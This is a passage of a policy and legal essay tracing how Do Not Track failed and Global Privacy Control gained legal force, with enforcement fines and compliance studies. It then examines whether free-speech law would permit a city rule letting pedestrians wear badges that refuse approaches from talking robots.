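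When a user switches on Do Not Track (DNT), the browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to each request. The line doesn't block anything, and any server that receives it can carry on as before. The final specification, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), gave sites a way to reply that they were honouring the request, but it did not define what honouring it required.

### From a list to a browser setting

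In 2007, consumer and privacy groups asked the FTC for a national do-not-track list modelled on the do-not-call registry. *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (2026), by Zimmeck, a computer scientist at Wesleyan University who helped create GPC, traces what became of the idea. Two privacy advocates, Chris Soghoian and Sid Stamm, turned the proposed list into a small Firefox add-on that put a DNT line in every request. A signal has an advantage over a registry because a tracker would have to identify each visitor before it could look them up in a registry.

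In 2010 the FTC recommended a browser setting of this kind, and by the end of 2012 all the major browsers had one. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a working group in September 2011 to agree on the details. Its members, who included companies, consumer organisations and researchers, soon disagreed about what the signal meant and who had to choose it.

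### What counted as tracking?

The W3C group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity "across multiple distinct contexts", and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. Sites under the same control count as one context. An advertising company that recognises the man at both the newspaper and the recipe site is therefore tracking him, but the newspaper can record every article he reads on its site. *Behavioral Targeting, a European Legal Perspective* (2026) notes that Amazon and Facebook could have kept analysing people's behaviour within their own sites. The definition would have restricted advertising firms without a popular site the most.

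Do Not Track also left open whether a company receiving the signal should stop collecting data or only stop showing targeted adverts. The W3C group gave its answer in a separate document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), which set out practices that a site could claim to follow. The main specification allowed for other sets of practices too, so "we honour Do Not Track" could mean different things on different sites. The do-not-call registry had less of this problem because people mostly agree on what a phone call is, although American courts now disagree about whether texts count.

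### Whose choice was a preset signal?

In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track (DNT) signal by default. Advertising companies objected that users should decide whether to refuse tracking. Their trade body, the Digital Advertising Alliance, told members they need not honour a signal that a browser maker had switched on. Mozilla kept DNT off by default in Firefox, arguing that the choice belonged to "the person behind the keyboard and not the software maker".

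On 7 September 2012, according to PPC Land's *Explaining DNT*, Roy Fielding, a co-editor of the DNT specification, changed Apache, a widely used program for running websites, so that it ignored DNT from Internet Explorer 10. The change lasted about a month. Microsoft kept DNT on by default until April 2015.

The final specification adopted the critics' position. A browser had to leave DNT unset unless choosing that browser implied a tracking preference. In the specification's invented examples, using an ordinary browser called SuperFred implied no preference, but using one called UltraPrivacyFred might.

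The critics were right that a preset is weak evidence of what a person wants, but silence is weak evidence too. The advertisers took silence as permission, yet objected when Microsoft took it as refusal. They also had a commercial reason to object, since honoring the signal from every copy of a leading browser would have cost them a great deal, whereas honoring it from a few privacy enthusiasts would have cost little. Because DNT was voluntary, they could decline to honor it.

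A prior-consent rule largely removes this dispute. *Behavioral Targeting, a European Legal Perspective* argues that companies in Europe should not track people who have set no preference, so leaving the preference unset there has the same effect as sending "DNT: 1".

U.S. states are still working out whether an opt-out signal that is on by default should count as a person's choice. Colorado's rules do not let a browser that comes pre-installed on a device send a legally binding opt-out by default, but they exempt privacy-protective software that people install themselves. The same browser can therefore be treated differently depending on how it got onto the device. California accepts that a person can opt out by choosing a product designed for privacy. Zimmeck argues that the test should be what a company has led its customers to expect. Apple markets Safari as private, so on this view it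 should be free to turn the signal on by default, and might even mislead customers if it didn't.

This is a good argument against Colorado's distinction, because we can learn little about what users want from how a browser reached their device. It is less convincing as evidence of any one person's choice, since many people buy an iPhone for other reasons, such as the camera.

### How few companies listened

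Microsoft's default also made it hard to know how many people wanted DNT, because a count of signals would mix deliberate refusals with unchanged settings. There is better evidence on how companies responded. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) examined the privacy policies of 25 companies that collect data across many sites and found that only nine mentioned DNT. One of them, Lotame, promised to obey the signal from any browser except Internet Explorer. Twitter, which had been the largest company to respect DNT, had recently stopped. Google did not honour it on its own sites or in services such as Google Analytics, according to *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024).

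The only law supporting DNT was a California one, in force from January 2014, which required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal. It did not require them to respect the signal, and Zimmeck reports that most disclosed that they didn't. The law may even have encouraged companies to refuse openly, since doing so avoided the legal risk of promising to comply and then failing to.

The working group closed on 17 January 2019, citing insufficient deployment and no sign of planned support. Apple removed the setting from Safari two months later, arguing that an unusual Do Not Track value made a browser easier to recognise and so could help trackers. Firefox has since removed the setting too.

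### A similar signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) was designed to exercise an existing legal right. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets people opt out of the sale and sharing of their personal information. "Sale" means transferring it for money or anything else of value, and "sharing" means transferring it so that others can target adverts based on a person's activity elsewhere. Opting out site by site was impractical, so in 2020 a coalition of researchers, browser makers, publishers and privacy groups proposed GPC as a signal that would opt people out automatically.

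A browser with GPC switched on adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GPC*, notes that servers must treat any other value as no signal, so GPC has no equivalent of "DNT: 0", which meant the user agreed to tracking. Code on the page can also read the setting directly, which suits advertising auctions that finish too quickly to wait for a server.

California has required businesses to honour GPC since January 2021. The duty covers companies that do business in the state above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of at least $25 million, and that sell or share personal data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), which combines the existing rules with draft amendments, sets out what such a business must do when the signal arrives:

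1. Stop selling and sharing data linked to that browser or device, including data in a profile that doesn't contain the person's name.
2. If it knows who the person is, for instance because she has logged in, apply the opt-out to her account and to offline sales of her data as well.
3. Process the opt-out without demanding more information from her.
4. Keep applying it to a known customer who later logs in from a device that doesn't send the signal.
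5. Show on the website that it has processed the opt-out.

The last duty has been mandatory only since January 2026. Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, complains that many sites carry it out with banners so confusing that he wonders whether the confusion is deliberate.

If the signal conflicts with a setting in the customer's account, the business must follow the signal, but it may point out the conflict and ask whether she agrees to the sale of her data. This is a sensible rule for a general refusal because it lets a person make exceptions without letting an old ticked box cancel the refusal.

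Under GPC, the newspaper may still record what the man reads and pass his data to contractors that work only on its behalf. It may not trade the data so that other companies can target him with adverts for knee supports. Lawmakers thus settled the question of definition that the W3C group had struggled with, and left companies free to use data from their own sites.

Rijo reports that several compliance trackers count twelve US states that required companies to honour opt-out signals by January 2026, though other counts are as low as eight. Colorado recognises only Global Privacy Control (GPC) as a universal opt-out, and companies have had to honour it since July 2024.

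### What ignoring the signal has cost

Sephora, the cosmetics chain, paid $1.2 million in August 2022, according to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* (2026). The next case among the examples in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) came almost three years later, in July 2025, when Healthline Media, which publishes health articles, settled for $1.55 million.

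Enforcement then sped up. In 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses, and the Californian agency, now known as CalPrivacy, has worked alongside the state's attorney general. The later sums come from CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* (2026) and De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*:

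| Company | Date | Sum | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Also had to change its practices |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Applied the signal only to the device that sent it |
| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | $1.10 million | Sells tickets for high school sports |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | A "Decline All" button still set off a tracker from Meta |
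| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Must now test its opt-outs every quarter |
| Filson | November 2026 | $217,987 | Could not afford a multi-million fine |

The Polaris investigation also led to Minnesota's first action under its privacy law. FedEx agreed to pay $2.975 million in the same month, but Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* describes that case as being about sharing data without offering any chance to opt out, rather than ignoring a signal.

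With Sephora and Healthline, the eight cases come to about $10.6 million. That overstates the price of ignoring GPC, because several companies had broken other rules as well. The order against Filson may worry businesses more than the fine, because the company had 30 days to stop all sales and sharing of data collected from devices and can't resume until it certifies that it meets detailed requirements.

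Browser signals suit this kind of enforcement unusually well because an investigator can visit a site with the signal off, visit again with it on, and record what changes. Nobody has to complain first, and the company can't hide its identity with a false phone number. Researchers can measure compliance from outside the company in the same way.

### How many sites comply?

In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (2025), Hausladen, Wang and colleagues sent an automated browser to 11,708 sites to check whether they recorded an opt-out when the browser sent GPC. The researchers looked at "privacy strings", short codes that tell a site's advertising partners whether a visitor has opted out. In April 2024, 45% of the 3,566 sites the researchers could assess recorded the opt-out in every string they used, up slightly from 44% in December 2023.

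That percentage covers only the sites that used at least one of these strings, about a third of those that appeared to sell or share data. Of all the sites that appeared to sell or share data, about 15% visibly passed on the refusal. Some of the rest may have obeyed in ways that the crawler couldn't see.

For the newest measurement, *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) crawled 7,896 popular sites from Californian internet addresses between August and November 2025, once without any opt-out and then with three different kinds. With GPC on, 46.6% of 1,310 sites that used an older advertising-industry string recorded the opt-out, as did 47.2% of 1,092 sites that used a newer one, up from 15% in April 2024.

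A correct string doesn't stop tracking unless somebody acts on it. Aziz and Wilson found that sites never sent either string to 82.7% of the advertising companies in their data. They also counted tracking pixels, which are invisible images that notify another company of a visit. Whichever way the crawler opted out, only 5–7% of sites stopped loading all pixels. Another 57–64% loaded fewer, and the rest loaded as many as before or more. Some of this tracking may be lawful, since a tracker might belong to a contractor whose agreement with the site is private.

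In March 2026 the privacy firm webXray tested more than 7,000 sites popular in California, with and without GPC. It found 55% set advertising cookies despite the signal. Google's cookies still appeared in 86% of cases, Meta's in 69% and Microsoft's in 50%, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026).

Google replied that the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft that it needs some cookies for operational purposes. They have a point about the method, because Californian law restricts selling and sharing data, and a company can set a cookie without doing either. Google states in its documentation that it shows only non-personalised adverts when it receives a GPC signal from applicable states, which counting cookies cannot confirm or disprove. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*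 adds that webXray sells its tool to litigators, so it gains from finding violations. But the companies are asking people to trust them about what happens to data after it leaves the browser, which neither users nor researchers can check.

About half of the sites that use the industry's strings pass the refusal on, and a smaller share of all sites visibly do so. Tracking falls by less than one would expect from either figure.

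### Where do European proposals stand?

The W3C group tried to revive DNT through European law. W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) connects the signal with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The group received extra time to discuss how a browser might manage consent, but it closed before the discussions produced any result.

A European Commission proposal on electronic privacy, which never became law, would have made browsers present a set of privacy options and require each user to pick one. Data protection authorities expressed "grave concern" and wanted protective settings from the start. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) reports that 81.2% of citizens who answered the Commission's consultation wanted the same, though people who answer such consultations probably care about privacy more than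 most. The assessment recommended making signals like DNT binding.

The current hope is draft Article 88b of the General Data Protection Regulation, which would support browser signals and is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Sebastian Zimmeck told the Californian regulator in August 2026 that the draft article's future was uncertain. He also suggested that Europeans could already treat GPC as withdrawing consent to behavioural advertising. In Europe, a binding signal would mainly spare people from answering cookie banners, since companies are already supposed to have consent before they track anyone.

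### Did the legal duty make the difference?

The two signals differ little in technique and a great deal in law:

| Part of the regime | Do Not Track | GPC in California |
|---|---|---|
| Way to refuse | Browser sends "DNT: 1" | Browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1" |
| Duty to obey | None; sites only had to disclose their response | Site must stop selling and sharing the data |
| Finding offenders | Sites are easy to test, their partners hard | The same |
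| Exemptions | Never settled in practice | Smaller businesses, contractors, a site's own use of data |
| Penalty | None for openly ignoring it | Fines and orders to stop |

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes similar signals for AI agents, attributes Do Not Track's failure to its reliance on self-regulation. Comparing Do Not Track with its successor can't prove this alone, because ten years of public argument about online privacy separate the two. Companies that respond to the same signal differently in different places provide better evidence.

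Google extended its restricted treatment of GPC users to eight more American states on 30 June 2025 and to Delaware and Oregon that November. Browsers send the same signal in every state, so Google could have applied the restriction to everyone at once. In August 2026 Senator Ron Wyden complained that many businesses ignore GPC when a user's IP address appears to be outside a state that protects it, according to MediaPost's *Many Businesses 'Selectively Ignore' Universal Opt-Outs, Senator Wyden Says* (2026). These companies can evidently read the signal, but many obey it only where the law requires them to.

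Evidence from banks supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) found that 64 of about 2,070 American bank websites (3%) respected GPC. A federal financial privacy law exempts much of banks' customer data from California's rules, and many small banks may fall below the rules' thresholds.

However, a legal requirement is not enough by itself. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* (Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that only 12% of sites respected GPC in August 2022, nineteen months after California's requirement took effect. The Sephora settlement came that same month, and by the end of 2023 Hausladen and colleagues found that 44% of sites respected GPC. The two studies chose their sites differently, which may explain part of the rise. Software that handles opt-outs for many websites at once probably helped too,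 but companies buy it largely because privacy laws exist.

The legal duty therefore seems to explain most of the improvement, and weak enforcement is a likely reason why compliance remained far from complete. If 55% of webXray's roughly 7,000 sites really broke the law, the $10.6 million in penalties since 2022 averages less than $3,000 for each of those nearly 4,000 sites. A large site could easily earn more than that by ignoring the signal, although a business that depends on advertising data must also consider the risk of an order like Filson's.

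To close some of the gaps, California's privacy agency formally proposed on 4 December 2026 that businesses must honour the signal before they load trackers (CalPrivacy, 2026). The timing matters because much consent software starts only after trackers have begun to run. The agency will take comments until 20 January 2027.

More people are also likely to send GPC. Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox have had it built in for some time, but Chrome added support only in 2026, as *SoK* (2025) notes. From 1 January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act requires every browser maker to offer an easy-to-use signal. The Act does not require them to turn it on by default, so people who never open their settings may still send nothing. But if many more people do send it, obeying will cost advertisers more, as Microsoft's default could have in 2012. Advertisers could openly refuse then, but now they would be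 breaking the law and could be caught if an investigator tested their site.

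## How far does free speech law let people refuse approaches in advance?

A law that made robots respect a refusal would restrict whom their operators may talk to, whereas laws on browser signals restrict what companies do with data. In the United States, an operator could therefore challenge the robot law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from government restriction. Anyone may ignore a stranger or shut the door, but the state raises a constitutional question if it punishes the stranger for approaching anyway.

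Bhagwat (2025), in *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy*, argues that someone who wants other private people to leave her alone has only an interest that the state may protect, not a constitutional right. The speaker does have a constitutional right, which in Bhagwat's view includes some choice of audience. For example, a ban on presidential campaign adverts in Pennsylvania would not become acceptable just because the candidates could still advertise in California.

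Courts first ask whether a rule depends on what the speaker says. If it does, the rule is content-based and courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The government rarely succeeds. Courts apply an easier test to content-neutral rules about the time, place or manner of speech. Such a rule must serve a significant interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, and it must leave speakers other good ways to reach people.

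### At the door and in the mailbox

Struthers, Ohio, an industrial town where many people worked at night and slept during the day, banned ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets. A court fined Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness, $10 for ringing a doorbell to deliver an invitation to a religious meeting. In Martin v. Struthers (1943), the Supreme Court struck down the ban because the town had made a decision that belonged to each householder. The Court added that a town could punish callers who ignored a householder's own notice, which is why ordinances that enforce no-soliciting signs have a firm legal basis.

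Eight years later, in Breard v. Alexandria, the Court upheld a Green River ordinance, which bans uninvited selling at every home in a town. Jack Breard, who ran a crew selling magazine subscriptions in Louisiana, argued that the ban violated freedom of the press. The majority gave more weight to householders' privacy and distinguished Martin's case because Breard was selling something.

That distinction is weaker today. The Court first held that the First Amendment protects commercial speech in 1976, in a case brought by consumers who wanted pharmacists to advertise drug prices. Since Central Hudson (1980), a restriction on truthful advertising has had to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than reasonably necessary. A town that banned all uninvited selling would now have to explain why signs and do-not-knock lists were not enough.

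Whether a law against unwanted mail survives a free speech challenge can depend on who decides what is unwanted. A 1967 federal law let anyone who had received an advert they considered sexually provocative have the Post Office order the sender to stop writing to them. Mailing companies sued and lost unanimously in Rowan v. Post Office (1970), where the Supreme Court held that a mailer's right to communicate ends "at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee". The householder alone decided what was provocative and could even object to a catalogue of dry goods. This broad discretion helped the law survive, because no official had to judge the mail.

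Five years earlier, in Lamont v. Postmaster General, the Court had unanimously struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it in writing. Both laws let the recipient decide whether to receive the mail. But in Lamont the government chose which mail to hold back, and anyone who wanted it had to tell the government so. A rule requiring prior consent for a category of speech that officials dislike is therefore much more likely to be struck down than an opt-out that covers whatever the recipient chooses.

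Watchtower v. Stratton (2002) concerned an Ohio village that required a permit from the mayor's office before anyone could go door to door to promote a cause. The Court ruled 8–1 that the village could not apply this rule to religious and political callers, because they would have had to tell the government before talking to their neighbours and give up their anonymity. A city that required permits for robots carrying political messages could expect the same objection, unless the permits dealt only with the robots' weight and brakes.

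Stratton also let residents register a refusal and post a sign, and nobody challenged that part. The Court cited it, along with the right not to answer the door, as ample protection for people who wanted no callers. The village's form suggested exemptions by topic, such as for Christmas carollers and political candidates, but each resident chose which to allow.

### On the phone

In September 2003, before enforcement of the national do-not-call registry began, a federal judge in Denver ruled against it because it covered sellers but not charities, whose calls are just as intrusive. In Mainstream Marketing v. FTC (2004), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision. It applied the test for commercial speech and found that sales calls caused most of the problem, so the government could address them first. It also stressed that the registry blocked calls only to people who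 had signed up. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The separate ban on robocalls to mobile phones also covers political calls, so courts review its exemptions more strictly. In 2015 Congress exempted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Political groups that wanted to make robocalls pointed out that callers could now use them to collect a student loan but not to seek support for a candidate. In Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants (2020), six justices found the exemption unconstitutional. Seven then voted to remove the exemption and keep the ban, so the political groups still could not make the calls.

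In 2015, the Fourth Circuit struck down South Carolina's ban on unsolicited commercial and political robocalls because it singled out those subjects. Indiana's law restricted more speech, banning nearly all robocalls without consent, but it treated all subjects alike. The Seventh Circuit upheld it for that reason in 2017, even against a group that wanted to make political calls. The law's exemptions were based on the caller's relationship to the person called, such as a school calling parents or an employer calling staff about their shifts.

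### On the pavement

In a case about abortion clinics, the Supreme Court came the closest it has come to recognising a right to refuse approaches in the street. The case concerned a 1993 Colorado law that applies within 100 feet of the entrance to any health-care facility. In that area, nobody may knowingly come within eight feet of another person, without that person's consent, to hand over a leaflet, display a sign or engage in "oral protest, education, or counseling". The law requires consent in advance, so it protects even people who have expressed no wish.

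In Hill v. Colorado (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law six to three. It considered the law content-neutral and accepted that the state could protect people from unwelcome speech. It found the burden on speakers modest, because eight feet is a normal distance for conversation and a speaker could stand still while others walked past. The word "knowingly" protected anyone who misjudged the distance. The law made leafleting harder, but leafleters could still stand near the path and hold out a leaflet. Three years earlier, in Schenck v. Pro-Choice Network, the Court had rejected a 15-foot moving zone, partly because it kept speakers too far away to talk normally.

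Later cases undermined much of this reasoning. In McCullen v. Coakley (2014), the Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that kept almost everyone out of a zone extending 35 feet from a clinic entrance. The law was content-neutral, but it burdened far more speech than necessary, since the state could have dealt with obstruction directly. The Court also said that the street is one of the few places where speakers can reach people who would otherwise tune them out, and it thought this was good for public debate.

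Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015) made it easier to show that a rule is content-based. The Arizona town set different size and time limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to events. A church with no permanent building objected to the strict limits on its directional signs. The Court applied strict scrutiny because the rules depended on a sign's message, even if the town did not intend to suppress anyone's views.

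Courts soon used Reed to strike down restrictions on begging. Springfield, Illinois, prohibited spoken requests for immediate donations of money in its downtown historic district, but allowed signs asking for money and spoken requests to send it later. The Seventh Circuit upheld the ban in 2014, then reversed itself in 2015. In Worcester, Massachusetts, a federal judge struck down an ordinance that, among other things, forbade people to keep asking for money after a refusal. Letting pedestrians refuse on the spot is about the mildest protection a city can give them, but Worcester's rule covered only requests for money. A rule against continuing to talk to anyone who had said no, whatever the subject, would have been much easier to defend.

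The Court softened Reed somewhat in City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022). It explained that a rule on solicitation is not content-based just because someone has to hear the words to recognise a request, as long as the rule does not single out a subject or viewpoint. That may help a city that regulates all solicitation equally, but it does little for one that regulates only begging.

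In February 2025 the Court refused to reconsider Hill. An anti-abortion group whose members wanted to talk calmly, one to one, with people outside clinics had challenged an ordinance in Carbondale, Illinois, that copied Colorado's law almost word for word. The City of Carbondale (2024) had told the Court that it had repealed the ordinance without ever enforcing it. Justice Thomas (2025) dissented from the refusal in *Coalition Life v. City of Carbondale, Illinois*, and Justice Samuel Alito would also have taken the case, but the Court needs four votes to hear one. The refusal didn't endorse Hill, but it left lower courts bound by a decision that a majority of the Court said in 2022 had distorted First Amendment doctrine.

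Thomas makes two main objections to Hill. The first is that Colorado's law depends on what the speaker intends to say, since someone may walk up to a stranger to ask the time but not to protest. The second is that the Court relied on an interest in avoiding unwelcome speech, although earlier cases had denied that the government may decide which speech is offensive enough to keep from unwilling listeners. The first objection seems right, because a police officer can't tell whether an approach breaks the law without knowing its purpose. The second is weaker when the listener, rather than the government, decides what is unwelcome.

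### Would a refusal badge survive?

An individual's refusal holds up better under free speech law than a state ban, mainly because it blocks less speech. In Struthers, the ban on ringing doorbells applied to households that would have welcomed a leaflet as well as those that wouldn't. A sign on one door turns callers away only from that household, and no official has to decide which messages are worth hearing. If the law exempts certain topics from such refusals, officials have to make that decision again, even when the exemptions look generous.

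Suppose a city adopts the following rule for its streets:

1. A robot must not start a conversation, on any subject, with a person who displays the city's refusal badge.
2. It may answer a badge wearer who speaks first.
3. It may stand still and display or play a message meant for everyone.
4. It may warn anybody of immediate danger.
5. An operator breaks the rule only if the robot recognised the badge or the operator carelessly let it miss badges.

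This rule seems content-neutral. An inspector would need to know who spoke first, but not whether the robot was selling umbrellas, collecting signatures or preaching. McCullen suggests this is the right test, because the Court there asked whether officials would have to examine a message's content to know whether someone had broken the law.

The danger exemption looks a little like an exemption by topic. Federal robocall law has long had a similar exemption for emergencies, which the Court left in place in Barr. The city could reduce the risk that a court would object by defining the exemption by the situation, such as a vehicle about to hit someone, rather than by a list of permitted messages. If a court still objected, it might remove the exemption and keep the ban, as the justices did with a different exemption in Barr. Robots would then be unable to warn people wearing the badge.

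The rule also leaves operators plenty of other ways to speak. A robot may approach anyone without a badge, and operators may send human canvassers to people who wear one. Even if most people on a street wore badges, each would have chosen to do so. Colorado's rule was stricter within its 100-foot zone because it treated everyone as having refused.

The main doubt is whether protecting a pedestrian from an interruption is a significant enough interest. Rowan settles the matter for the home, but on the street a city can rely only on Hill, which could be overruled, and must answer McCullen's argument that people benefit from hearing speakers they would rather avoid. An operator could argue that the badge lets people shut out speakers in advance, which they aren't supposed to be able to do on the street.

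The city's best reply is that the badge blocks approaches only from machines. In Kovacs v. Cooper (1949), the Supreme Court upheld a Trenton, New Jersey, ordinance against trucks that broadcast loud and raucous sound. According to the lead opinion, a passer-by can decline a pamphlet but has hardly any way to escape a loudspeaker, even on the street, unless the city protects them. A polite robot is easier to escape than a sound truck, but refusing twenty of them on one street could be tiresome, and a city could fairly treat the number of machines as part of the problem.

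A rule that covers only robots would still need a reason for exempting humans. Robocall law offers a precedent, since it treats artificial voices more strictly than live callers and courts have repeatedly accepted this. The city would do well to collect evidence first, such as how often robots approach each pedestrian and how many keep talking after a refusal. It would also have to decide whether the rule covers a housebound campaigner who speaks through a robot by video. It would be hard to justify barring her from approaching badge wearers while allowing a volunteer beside the robot to do so. An exemption for conversations that a human conducts live would not depend on the subject discussed, but it would give operators a reason to pretend that a human was speaking.

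A more cautious city might ban only sales approaches to badge wearers and rely on the more lenient test for limits on commercial speech. Mainstream Marketing supports this, but City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network (1993) shows the risk. Cincinnati ordered the removal of 62 newsracks that held commercial publications and left between 1,500 and 2,000 newspaper racks in place. The Supreme Court struck down the order because the newspaper racks blocked the pavement and spoiled the view just as much. A sales-only badge rule would have the same flaw if charities owned most of the robots that bothered pedestrians, but it would probably survive if nearly all of the robots were advertising, much as sales calls made up most of the unwanted calls in 2003.

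The broader rule is better because it would let people refuse the approach itself, whoever was behind it. It would probably survive a free speech challenge too, though this is much less certain than it is for the do-not-call registry. A city could also offer badges that let wearers refuse only some subjects, like Stratton's form. Wearers would choose the topics, but from a list the city had written, and a court might ask why the city had offered only those.

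### Is a robot's pitch its operator's speech?

All of this assumes that the First Amendment protects what a robot says. If it doesn't, a city could ban talking robots, or require consent before each conversation, without meeting any of these tests.

In the best-known case, a mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of intimate exchanges with the company's companion chatbot. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech (Dobson Santiago, 2026, *The Listener's First Amendment*). The company had compared the chatbot to video games, which the First Amendment covers, but had not explained to her satisfaction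 how the two were alike.

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle this and related lawsuits, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Other courts have given only hints. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. The law firm alert *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts this ruling with the Florida case and says it suggests that chatbot output could be expressive speech. Dobson Santiago, reading the ruling more carefully, finds that the judge applied ordinary defamation law, including a fault standard that comes from the First Amendment, but never decided whether the output was protected.

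In August 2026, a Californian judge refused to block a state law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of their own interests and not speech (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The case concerned selecting posts, so it offers little guidance on machines that compose their own sentences. In another pending case, a widow is contesting OpenAI's free-speech defence over ChatGPT's alleged role in planning a shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

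Opponents of constitutional protection for AI output argue that a language model has no intention to communicate, so what it produces isn't speech. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) draws on a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who describe a language model as stitching words together by probability, without reference to meaning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues instead that strings of words are speech by definition, and that a chatbot's lack of rights is irrelevant because the companies that publish its words have rights. The civil liberties group FIRE likewise argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that using AI should not weaken a speaker's constitutional protection. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) worries that the alternative to protection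 is a government that decides what AI may say.

The companies have the better argument when a robot delivers a pitch that its operator wrote, because the robot is only relaying the operator's speech. The question is harder when the operator tells a language model to sell umbrellas and the model improvises. In Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether choices that a company leaves to AI still express the company's own judgment. The operator has chosen to advertise umbrellas, though, and a court would probably treat at least that choice as the operator's speech. Barrett's question would apply fully to an agent that picked its own cause and audience.

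Dobson Santiago proposes to avoid the puzzle by focusing on the audience. A person who reads a chatbot's answer has an interest in receiving it, whatever produced the words. That argument is persuasive when someone has opened the chatbot and typed a question. It doesn't support a robot that accosts a badge wearer, because she has said that she doesn't want to listen. The operator would have to rely on its own right to speak instead of her interest in listening.

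An operator that claims the speech as its own would also find it awkward to deny responsibility for the approach. In an August 2026 case on the federal hacking law, the Ninth Circuit treated a person, not the AI agent, as the one who gains access to a computer, according to Techdirt. Similar reasoning would make the operator the one who spoke to the pedestrian, although the ruling was not about free speech.

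Because the law is unsettled, a city should write its rule as if robots' speech had full protection. The badge rule might survive on that assumption. A complete ban on talking robots would probably fail, and would be safe only if courts decided that machine output isn't speech.

### Could a rule about distance avoid the problem?

A city might try to avoid the question of whether a robot's output is speech by regulating only the robot's movement. Its rule could forbid any robot, whether or not it talks, to come within eight feet of a badge wearer. Cities already limit the speed and weight of delivery robots without raising any free-speech issue, and an inspector could measure the distance from a video with the sound off.

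A badge wearer in the middle of a ten-foot pavement leaves only five feet on each side, so even a silent delivery robot could not legally pass her. To let such robots pass, the city would have to forbid only approaches made in order to talk. The rule would then depend on the robot's purpose and would again regulate speech, which the city had tried to avoid. Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar objection in Hill, that the lawfulness of an approach depended on what the speaker intended to say.

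A rule against approaching people restricts speech even if its text never mentions talking, because walking up to someone is how a face-to-face conversation starts. The Court accepted in McCullen that distance can prevent a speaker from having a quiet, personal conversation. A distance rule would still face the test for content-neutral laws, even if lawmakers called it a rule on conduct.

A rule against following people would be easier to defend. Britain's fundraising code limits human fundraisers to three steps alongside a person, and a law could similarly bar robots from travelling alongside anyone who keeps walking. It would have to allow for delivery robots going the same way, perhaps by requiring them to slow down or overtake. The rule would restrict little speech because a robot could still make its first remark. It would also protect people who had never heard of the badge, but it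 wouldn't prevent the first interruption, which badge wearers most want to avoid.

### Why Europe starts from a different place

European courts also protect speech, but they weigh it against privacy more openly. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society to protect the rights of others, including the right to respect for private life under Article 8. Unlike in the United States, a rule that depends on the subject of the speech is not presumed invalid.

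The difference is clearest outside abortion clinics. In December 2022 the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Northern Ireland bill that created zones of at least 100 metres in which people may not try to influence those using the clinic. That distance is more than nine times that of the 35-foot zones struck down in Massachusetts, and the Northern Ireland law targets a particular kind of message. The court accepted the restriction because it protected women's privacy and dignity at a vulnerable moment, and protesters could still make their case elsewhere.

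Advertising gets even less protection. EU law requires prior consent for marketing by email and by automated calling machines. It lets each country choose the default for live sales calls, so France could change from opt-out to opt-in. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also bans outright staying at or returning to a consumer's home after being told not to, and persistent unwanted selling by phone, email or similar means. An American court would ask why these rules covered sellers but not charities, while in Europe the answer is that they are consumer protection laws.

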